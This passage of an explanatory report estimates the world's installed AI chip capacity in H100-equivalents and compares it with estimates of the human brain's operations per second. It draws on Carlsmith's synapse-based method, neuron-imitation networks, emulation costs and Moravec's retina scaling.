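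The extrapolation also fits a figure from after mid-2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The extrapolation implies that companies bought a little under 8 million H100e that quarter, so Broadcom's TPUs would make up about a quarter of the total, which is plausible for the second-largest supplier, after NVIDIA.

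### How many of them are running?

A chip that NVIDIA has sold may still be on its way to a server factory or sitting in a building that has no power yet. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many are in use from earlier sales. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, those running at the end of 2025 had been sold by the end of September, and they total about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, the total is about 12 million.

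There is little evidence on the delay between a chip's sale and its use. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. But NVIDIA can book a sale well before a cloud company receives the chips, for instance when it sells to a server manufacturer. Because the stock is growing so quickly, even a short delay makes a large difference to how much of it is running. Of the 45 million H100e sold by early December 2026, about 36 million would have been running with a one-quarter delay and 29 million with a two-quarter delay.

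These chips have many owners and users. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. The AI developer Anthropic probably had over a million, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about 5 million H100e, a quarter of all sold, but about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. The five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's running AI chips. Much of the rest runs smaller developers' models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

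### A higher figure from the trade press

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, implies a much larger total. Citing Epoch AI, Liang reported that more than 60 giant AI data centers had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e in July 2026, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. Dividing 12 million by 0.27 gives a world total of about 44 million H100e.

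The article's figures of 12 million H100e and 27% imply a total of about 44 million H100e, which can't be right if Epoch AI's other figures are. Companies had bought only about 31 million H100e by then, and 20 to 25 million of those would have been running. The two numbers most likely describe different things. The 60 data centers include some still under construction, so the 12 million probably includes chips that hadn't been installed yet, while the 27% is a share of computing already deployed, or only 5 to 7 million H100e.

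Electric power provides a separate way to check the total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its list of sites covered 44% of global AI computing in September 2026. The list has since grown from 86 sites to 96, and Epoch AI puts their combined capacity at 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The amount of computing this power supports depends on the chips. The site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e, and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which is full of Trainium chips, needs about 1.3. At those rates, 15.1 gigawatts supports 12 to 19 million H100e. If that is 44% of the world's total, the total is 27 to 42 million.

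The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the ten extra sites must have raised the list's share above 44%. The range easily includes the early December estimate of 29 to 36 million based on sales figures. It is too wide to confirm that estimate, but it doesn't depend on NVIDIA's revenue or on guesses about chip prices.

### How fast is the total growing?

Published growth rates for AI computing run from 2.5-fold to sixfold a year, mainly because they refer to different quantities and periods:

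| What grew | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of all chips sold | since 2022, as of January 2026 | 3.3 times a year |
| Stock of all chips sold | during 2025 | about 3 times |
| Stock of all chips sold | year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times |
| New chips sold per quarter | during 2023 | about 6 times |
| New chips sold per year | 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.7 times |
| New chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | about 2.5 times a year |

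Growth of the stock has slowed from about 3 times a year to 2.6. The stock grew faster than sales after the surge of 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for H100s, and its growth rate is now falling towards that of sales. The slowdown therefore does not mean that sales have weakened.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth is slowing as well, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It could also be a lull between two generations of chips. NVIDIA has begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had not booked any sales of it by the end of July 2026.

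The growth of the stock matters most for the crossing date, because the stock would have to match the human total. At 2.6-fold a year, it multiplies by ten in about 2.4 years, less than half the five years in the tenfold-in-five-years rule.

### Everything that is not an AI chip

Nobody has counted the world's other computers the way Epoch AI counts AI chips, but their total capacity can be roughly estimated by multiplying the number of machines of each kind by a typical speed. The only usable published total is for ordinary servers, which had a capacity of 497 exaFLOP/s in 2023, according to the Chinese series. At 15% growth a year, in line with that series, their capacity would have reached about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s by mid-2026.

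For the other machines, these are the speeds that manufacturers advertise for some typical products:

- Sony rates the PlayStation 5 at 10.3 teraFLOP/s in 32-bit numbers, and its 16-bit speed is twice that.
- Apple rates the AI circuits in the A18, an iPhone chip from 2024, at 35 trillion operations per second. Cheap and older phones manage a small fraction of this, and many have no such circuits.
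- NVIDIA advertises 242 trillion operations per second for the RTX 4060, a mid-range graphics card for gamers. That assumes sparsity, so the dense speed is about 121 trillion. Many gamers have older cards without matrix circuits.
- Microsoft requires at least 40 trillion operations per second from the AI circuits of the laptops it brands as Copilot+ PCs. Most PCs in use are older than that brand.

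The averages in the table below are guesses that allow for these older and cheaper machines, and the machine counts are round assumptions. For PCs without a gaming card, the 32-bit speed comes from the Chinese rule of thumb that two million notebooks provide one exaFLOP/s. The last column uses the 16-bit speed for consoles, as Epoch AI does for chips without 8-bit arithmetic. The server estimate assumes that 8-bit arithmetic runs four times as fast as 32-bit.

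| Machines | Number in use | 32-bit FLOP/s, each | 32-bit FLOP/s, all | 8-bit operations per second, each | 8-bit operations per second, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 5 billion | 5 × 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| PCs without a gaming card | 1.3 billion | 5 × 10^11 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^12 | 6.5 × 10^21 |
| PCs with a gaming card | 200 million | 10^13 | 2 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^13 | 10^22 |
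| Powerful game consoles | 100 million | 10^13 | 10^21 | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Ordinary servers | | | 7 × 10^20 | | 3 × 10^21 |
| Total | | | 7 × 10^21 | | 5 × 10^22 |

The 32-bit total is believable. AI Impacts put the combined computing capacity of graphics chips at 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in early 2023, and three years of modest growth would bring that close to this total.

The 8-bit total is less certain, because more than half of it comes from phones. The total falls to about 3 × 10^22 operations per second if the average phone can perform only 2 × 10^12, and rises to about 7 × 10^22 if it can perform 10^13.

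### Do AI chips hold most of the world's capacity?

AI chips probably hold most of the world's computing capacity, measured in 8-bit arithmetic. In early December 2026 they had 9 × 10^22 operations per second, roughly two thirds of the total, while everything else had about 5 × 10^22. Their share is more than half even on the high guess for phones. At the end of 2024 AI chips had only 1.3 × 10^22, so phones, PCs and consoles were almost certainly ahead.

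AI chips are still well behind the world's other machines in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 6.7 × 10^13 such operations per second, so 45 million of them would perform 3 × 10^21, less than half of what the other machines can do. The real figure for AI chips is lower still, because designers have used most of the extra silicon in newer models to speed up low-precision matrix arithmetic, which is the work these chips were built for and the only kind in which they lead.

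AI chips do by far the most computing. Epoch AI says that AI data centers typically draw 60–80% of the power they have available, which suggests that their chips are busy most of the time. Phones and PCs are idle for most of the day. Hilbert and López found that people used 6–9% of the installed capacity of general-purpose computers in 2007. If a similar share holds for consumer devices today, AI chips do more than nine tenths of the computing. This comparison is crude because neither power draw nor hours of use measures arithmetic directly, but the gap is so wide that AI chips would still be ahead even if the estimates had large errors.

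Including Bitcoin mining chips would greatly increase all of these totals. But these chips can compute only one function, called a hash, and can't run a neural network, so it makes sense to leave them out of a comparison with brains. In 2025 the Bitcoin network passed 10^21 hashes per second, and each hash takes several thousand simple operations on 32-bit whole numbers. That makes more than 10^24 operations per second, over ten times the 8-bit capacity of all the world's AI chips combined.

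Without them, the world's machines could perform about 1.4 × 10^23 8-bit operations per second in early December 2026, or about half as many at 16 bits. A baseline of 10^23, for either AI chips alone or all of these machines, is accurate enough to calculate when AI hardware would pass the human total. A 40% error in the baseline would move that date by less than nine months if capacity grows tenfold every five years, and by about four months if it grows 2.6-fold a year.

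## How many operations per second does a brain perform, judging by its cells and signals?

A computer performing between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second could probably match one human brain, judging by the number of signals that pass between brain cells. If machine capacity grows tenfold every five years, the dates when AI hardware would pass the human total are 20 years apart for the low and high ends of this range. Simulating the brain's biology would take far more computing, from about 10^18 to 10^25 or more operations per second, depending on how much biological detail the simulation includes.

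### Why there is no single answer

Researchers estimate a brain's operations per second by asking how much arithmetic a computer would need to get the same result. They do this because a brain has no circuits that add or multiply numbers on the ticks of a clock, so nobody can write a specification for it like the one for an H100. The estimate depends on what they mean by "the same result".

Matching the brain can mean matching its performance. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) looked for a number of operations per second that would be enough to do any cognitive task a person can do, such as solving a software problem or reviewing a scientific paper. He wrote the study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer can work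 out a number of bricks that would be enough, although a cleverer design might need fewer. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to.

It can also mean the same inner workings. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which would not qualify. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the actual memory.

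Carlsmith's main approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, borrows from both. It models the signals between brain cells, but only in as much detail as performance requires. (His other three methods start from the brain's abilities, its energy use and its internal communication.)

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in receiving and sending signals. Its branches, called dendrites, collect signals from other cells. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, which are junctions with other neurons. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a gap of about 20 nanometres and push the next neuron's voltage up or down. The size of the push is the synapse's weight, which changes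 with experience.

The number of neurons in the human brain is fairly certain. Azevedo and colleagues counted 86 billion in 2009, give or take about 8 billion, and Carlsmith rounds this up to 10^11. About 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, which makes up a tenth of the brain's mass.

The number of synapses is less certain, because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates put it at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in total. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still found reliable whole-brain counts hard to obtain.

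Neurons' average firing rate is even harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and many older estimates of the brain's computing assumed average rates of about that size. Recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and even these rates may overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in part of a cat's visual cortex hardly ever fire.

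The brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire on average. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated the energy used by each firing, or spike, and concluded that neurons in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire about 0.16 times per second on average. When he chose assumptions that all understate the energy used, he still got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Carlsmith gives these energy calculations the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

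### Multiplying it out

The basic estimate is a product of three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Spikes reaching all synapses per second | 10^13 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
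| Operations per second | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

The low and high columns are Carlsmith's. The middle column gives the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale. Its result, 10^15, is also the figure Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough.

The low figure of one operation per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse. In this model, a spike changes the next neuron's voltage by the synapse's weight, which a program can reproduce with one addition. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough for this, since synapses seem to have few distinguishable strengths. His range can therefore be compared directly with the 8-bit capacity of AI chips. At its peak, one H100 performs about twice as many operations per second as the middle estimate for one brain.

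The high figure allows for details that the simplest model leaves out. A synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that modeling this takes 40 operations per spike, and that learning takes at least 10 more. A hundred operations would cover both, with a margin for the randomness of neurotransmitter release.

Carlsmith lists nine earlier estimates that use much the same multiplication. They run from about 10^12 to 10^17, mostly because of different assumptions about synapse counts and firing rates. Their agreement only weakly supports his range, since all nine would be wrong if spikes at synapses were the wrong thing to count.

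### The cost of working out when a neuron fires

A program also has to work out whether each neuron fires. This might seem negligible, because there are at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. But in Carlsmith's sum a synapse needs arithmetic only when a spike arrives, once per second or less, whereas most programs update a neuron's voltage hundreds or thousands of times per second. The cost depends on how much of the cell the program models:

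| Model of a neuron | Operations per time step | Time step | Operations per second for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of an artificial neural network, which passes on its total input if it is above zero | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many real firing patterns | 13 | 1 millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |

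These compute estimates happen to span the same range as those for synapses. Counting both, plus learning, would triple the total, but Carlsmith ignores the difference because the inputs are so rough.

Neuroscientists disagree about which model is good enough. Anthony Zador told Carlsmith that very simple models of firing are probably adequate. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of a worm's nervous system, was more sympathetic to high estimates. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model includes more than performance requires, and he expects many computational neuroscientists to agree. The most demanding of these three models needs 10,000 times as much computation as the least demanding, a difference as large as the whole range for synapses.

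### Networks trained to imitate one neuron

Researchers have tried to measure a neuron's complexity by training artificial networks to imitate one. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex. The network explained 94% of the variation in that output, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. This suggested that a neuron's dendrites do some processing of their own, but not much.

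In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) set a harder test by training networks to predict a neuron's output to the millisecond. They also used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, this time from the fifth layer of the cortex. A good match required a network with five to eight layers. The complexity came mainly from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapses whose response to a neurotransmitter depends on the voltage of the receiving cell. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

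Carlsmith used a 2020 draft of the study to estimate what this would imply for a whole brain. The network in the draft had seven layers and received signals from 1,278 synapses. For each millisecond of the neuron's activity, it needed about 5.7 million multiplications in the first layer and 3.4 million in the other six combined, plus one addition for each multiplication. That comes to about 2 × 10^10 operations per second for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 for 10^11 neurons, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

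He did not treat this as strong evidence, partly because a smaller network might do the same job. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a smaller network that does so, using the same data. Its design is closer to that of a neuron, with a small set of internal values that fade over time, as a cell's voltage does. One version also adds up the signals from neighbouring synapses before processing them further, as a branch of a dendrite might.

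Spieler and colleagues compared how many parameters different networks need to reach a score of 0.991 for predicting spikes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The type of network that Beniaguev and colleagues used needs about 10 million. A standard network with a memory needs 266,000, the neuron-like network 53,000, and the version with branches 8,000.

The number of parameters gives a rough estimate of the operations per second. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the network with 8,000 parameters needs 1.6 × 10^7 operations per second. For 10^11 neurons, that makes 1.6 × 10^18, less than a thousandth of the earlier figure. The earlier figure was higher mainly because its network was poorly designed for the task, and the drop did not reflect any new findings about neurons. A better design might lower the new figure too.

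Multiplying by 10^11 also overestimates the total, because most neurons are much simpler than the one in these studies. Four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses. If only the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum are as complex as a pyramidal neuron, the total falls to about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, close to the top of Carlsmith's range.

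These figures may still be too low. The networks imitated a computer model of a neuron, and that model may leave out something important. Nobody can run the same test on a living neuron because nobody can record all the signals that reach it.

Needing a large network to imitate a neuron would not prove that the neuron does much useful computing, either. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this more directly by teaching a living neuron a task that normally needs a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons are far more powerful than the simple models assume. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he very much doubted a neuron could do it.

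### What could raise the estimate?

**Finer time steps.** The largest reduction in Carlsmith's total comes from counting operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and one operation per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.1 milliseconds as the typical step, which raises the range to 10^18 to 10^19. Some brain processes are even faster, such as those in an owl's hearing system, where neurons respond to timing differences of less than 0.01 milliseconds. But if nothing relevant happens at a synapse between spikes, the extra updates result from the simulation's design and are weak evidence of how much the brain computes.

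**Computation in dendrites.** Dendrites can do more than add up signals. For example, a branch may respond strongly only when several signals arrive together. Carlsmith uses an example to show why this need not add many operations. A neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions, plus about 10 operations to convert the sum into an output, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among 10 branches that each convert their own sum, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, they cannot have more such branches than inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold.

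This limit applies only if the program also updates every synapse at every step. In Carlsmith's lower estimate, a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second needs about one operation per millisecond. Updating 100 branches every millisecond would then take at least 100 times as many operations as the synapses do. Carlsmith considers dendrites probably the largest uncertainty in how many operations it takes to work out when neurons fire.

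Simple learning rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, take perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. A more elaborate model of the synapse, which Benna and Fusi designed in 2016 to keep new memories from erasing old ones, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. All of these fit within 100 operations per spike if the rest of the model takes few operations.

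Slower changes add very little to the operation count. In adult mice, only 3–5% of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane. If so, the count would be much higher, because the brain has far more ion channels than synapses.

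**Other chemical signals.** Neurons also release larger molecules called neuropeptides, which spread through the fluid between cells and affect whole groups of neurons. Neuropeptides influence behaviour, but releasing a single packet can take several hundred spikes. A program would need few extra operations to model signals this rare and imprecise.

**Glial cells.** The brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, most of them glia. (Many scientists long believed that glia outnumbered neurons ten to one.) Glia do more than support neurons. In zebrafish, one type tracks how often the fish's actions fail and then triggers a change in behaviour. But even if modelling the average glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, the total would only about double. The increase is probably smaller, since a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

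### What could lower it?

The brain may use many neurons to do the job of one reliable part, because synapses are noisy. Depending on the synapse, a spike releases neurotransmitter anywhere from less than 10% to more than 90% of the time. Averaging over many neurons would reduce this noise, but a computer doesn't have this noise, so it wouldn't need the averaging.

Recordings from living brains also show a lot of redundancy. Wärnberg and Kumar reported in 2017 that about ten variables capture most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. A program that could work directly with those variables would need far fewer operations than one that tracks every cell. Carlsmith put this possibility at the top of his list for further research. It is unclear how much of the activity a program could compress this way before its performance suffered.

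Counting parts can also greatly overestimate a computer's power. NVIDIA's V100, an older AI chip, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 ticks per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one operation per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10^19 operations per second, which is 200,000 times the real speed of about 10^14. Carlsmith's method could overestimate the brain's power in the same way by counting synapses. It could also underestimate it if the simple models leave out something that performance depends on, but he finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than the reasons for a higher one.

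### The cost of copying the biology

An emulation needs more computing because it has to reproduce processes inside the cells, whether or not they help the brain perform. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost at different levels of detail in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their figures for the three levels that participants in a workshop thought most plausible:

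| Level | What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | The firing of each neuron and the changing state of each synapse | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages in different parts of each neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in those parts | 10^25 |

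Carlsmith points out that Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^18 for the spiking network doesn't seem to fit their own method. Multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 operations and 1,000 time steps per second gives 10^19. With either figure, the spiking network models much the same signals as Carlsmith's sum but needs more operations, largely because it updates every synapse at every time step.

The two higher levels add processes that a computer may not need to match a person's performance. The workshop poll is weak evidence that an emulation needs them, because it was informal and its participants were not representative. Sandberg and Bostrom's highest estimate, 10^43 FLOP/s, is for modelling the random behaviour of single molecules.

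In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needs of two fairly simple kinds of brain emulation. The simpler one uses basic spiking neurons and synapses whose effects rise and fade. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments, applies the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to each, and includes short-term changes in synapse strength. They found that a single modern GPU could emulate the brain of a worm or a fruit fly, while a mouse brain would probably need a small cluster of GPUs.

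Emulating a human brain would take a large cluster, but no larger than xAI's Colossus, which at that point had 100,000 H100s and a peak of about 10^20 16-bit operations per second. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce the computation needed by several orders of magnitude, even for the more detailed emulation. That would bring it much closer to Carlsmith's range, so much of the gap between emulation and performance estimates comes from how the emulation programs work.

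Both emulations leave out glia, neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave) and long-term changes in synapses, so they could not form new memories. Adding these would increase the computation required by an unknown amount.

Simulations of a mammal's brain are now limited mainly by memory and the connections between chips, not peak speed. About every two years over the past two decades, peak computing speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and connection speed by a factor of 1.4. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 42,400 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

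In 2024 Lu and colleagues ran a human-scale brain model on 14,000 GPUs, but it simplified the biology. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a human brain. The complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain covers only about 140,000 neurons, and even a full wiring map does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Scientists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. Models based on that map can reproduce particular behaviours, but in 2020 Carlsmith reported that no simulated worm yet behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

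The worm models are limited by data rather than computing power, since one GPU is enough to run them. As of 2025, no method could record every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Without such recordings, researchers have little to check an emulation against, and they cannot tell which of Sandberg and Bostrom's levels a faithful copy of a brain would need.

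## What do the brain's abilities, energy use and internal communication say about its computing?

Most estimates based on the brain's abilities or internal communication put the computing needed to match it between 10^12 and 10^18 operations per second. Its energy use suggests an upper limit of roughly 10^21 to 10^22. Counting the signals between brain cells gave 10^13 to 10^17, which is within the first range. This agreement is mildly reassuring because some of these methods don't require a guess about what happens at a synapse, though they require other guesses that are just as rough.

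### Moravec's retina

Machines can already do the jobs of some parts of the brain. If such a part makes up a known fraction of the brain, dividing the machine's computing by that fraction gives a figure for the whole. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, tried this with the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Hans Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had worked on computer vision since the early 1970s, so he knew how much computing a similar job took in a robot. His calculation has four steps:

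1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each carries a signal from one patch of the image, showing where the light changes across space (an edge) or over time (motion).
2. The retina processes about ten images per second, so it makes about 10 million of these detections per second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
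4. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Matching the whole brain takes 10^14 instructions per second, or 10^8 MIPS.

This works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate one. He assumed that very efficient programs would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

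Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose machine. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that share. A third or a three-hundredth might have sounded plausible too, and would have made the estimate ten times lower or higher.

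The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass his estimate for the brain, 10^8 MIPS, within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could do. He thought AI would have to wait until the hardware cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec predicted. NVIDIA's RTX 4060, a gaming card that went on sale in 2023 for about $300, can perform up to about 1.2 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second. An 8-bit operation is not the same as one of Moravec's instructions, and the card is several times slower in 32-bit arithmetic, but it is within about a factor of ten of his target on either measure. Moravec allowed more time for the robots themselves, and in the magazine article *Rise of the Robots* he expected machines of this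 speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* how his estimate of the brain's computing speed rose a hundredfold. In the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain and in computer circuits and got 10^12 operations per second. In the 1980s he started from the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead and got 10^14. The last increase hardly changed his forecast, because the price of computing had also begun to fall faster.

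### How much bigger than a retina is a brain?

Moravec's figure for the retina was the same in the 1980s and the 1990s. Only the scaling factor changed, and it can change much more than that. Carlsmith collected several ways of comparing a brain with a retina:

| Compared by | Brain as a multiple of the retina | Resulting operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
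| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Number of synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

Moravec put the weight of a retina at 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar calculated 0.4. Researchers also disagree about which row to use. Moravec preferred mass and volume because neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting them overstates the retina's size relative to the brain. Anders Sandberg replied that the two tissues differ too much in structure to be meaningfully compared by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

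The retina is also not typical of the brain. It has fewer connections, its signals flow mostly in one direction, and it probably learns less, so the rest of the brain might do more computing per neuron. But Moravec argued that vision matters so much for survival that evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several retina researchers who spoke to Carlsmith were fairly sympathetic to estimating the whole brain's computing by scaling up from the retina.

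Deciding what counts as doing the retina's job is also difficult. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, adjusts to changes in light, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Moravec's robot programs did none of these other things.

Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the signals a retina sends. Carlsmith estimated that a 2019 network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, based on salamander retinas, needs about 10^7 FLOP/s for each of the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. A 2017 network by Batty and colleagues, based on primate cells, needs about 10^8. Moravec's calculation works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each cell. Scaling up from the networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

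Carlsmith doubts that the extra functions of the retina explain a gap of four or five orders of magnitude. Predicting the exact timing of a cell's signals may be much harder than extracting the useful information from an image. The networks may also be far larger than necessary, since their designers were not looking for the smallest one that works. Networks that imitate single neurons were oversized in this way, and a better design reduced their computing to less than a thousandth of the original amount. Carlsmith therefore treats these high figures as weak evidence.

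### Networks that recognise images

The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, is a larger sample of the brain. Carlsmith compared it with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category is among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, which is roughly as good as a person. The network needs 10^9 operations per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

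Some evidence suggests that such networks and the visual cortex do related things. Both contain units that respond to edges at particular angles. In 2019 Cadena and colleagues used a network trained on photographs to predict the firing of cells in monkeys' V1, the first stage of the visual cortex. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in firing that any model could have explained.

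The rest of the calculation is:

brain estimate = 10^10 FLOP/s × enlargement needed for human performance / share of the brain doing the job

Carlsmith had to guess both the enlargement and the share. He assumed that the visual cortex contains 1–10% of the brain's neurons:

| | Enlargement of the network | Part of the visual cortex doing the job | Share of the whole brain | FLOP/s for the brain |
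|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 times | 10% | 0.1–1% | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 100 times | 1% | 0.01–0.1% | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1,000 times | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003–0.03% | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle row, for example, the enlarged network needs 10^12 FLOP/s. If this network replaces a ten-thousandth of the brain, replacing the whole brain would take 10^16 FLOP/s.

The size of the enlargement depends on what counts as equal performance. The network has to be as useful as a person across the same range of situations, though it need not make the same mistakes. A person can recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, as well as individual objects such as a particular mug, and the optic nerve has about seven times as many fibres as the network has input values. Older classifiers also coped badly with unfamiliar photographs, and the accuracy of some fell by 40–45% when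 Barbu and colleagues tested them in 2019 on new pictures of everyday objects. A later model did better, but needed about 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2. The factor of 1,000 combines this 100 with another factor of ten for further improvements, a number Carlsmith admits he more or less made up.

The choice of task also matters. Naming what is in a picture is easier than also marking where each object is. One of the best networks for the harder task in 2020 was designed to be efficient, but it still needed 300 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B2.

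The share of the brain that classifies images is even harder to estimate, because the visual cortex also does other things. In mice, the same V1 cells respond both to pictures and to the animal's own movements. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 V1 cells in monkeys, and the picture explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of them. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and there may be no right answer.

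Carlsmith still takes this calculation as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is not far too low. The result is well above 10^17 only if one assumes that EfficientNet-B2 does less than a thousandth of the work of a network that would replace only 1% of V1.

### Speech and translation

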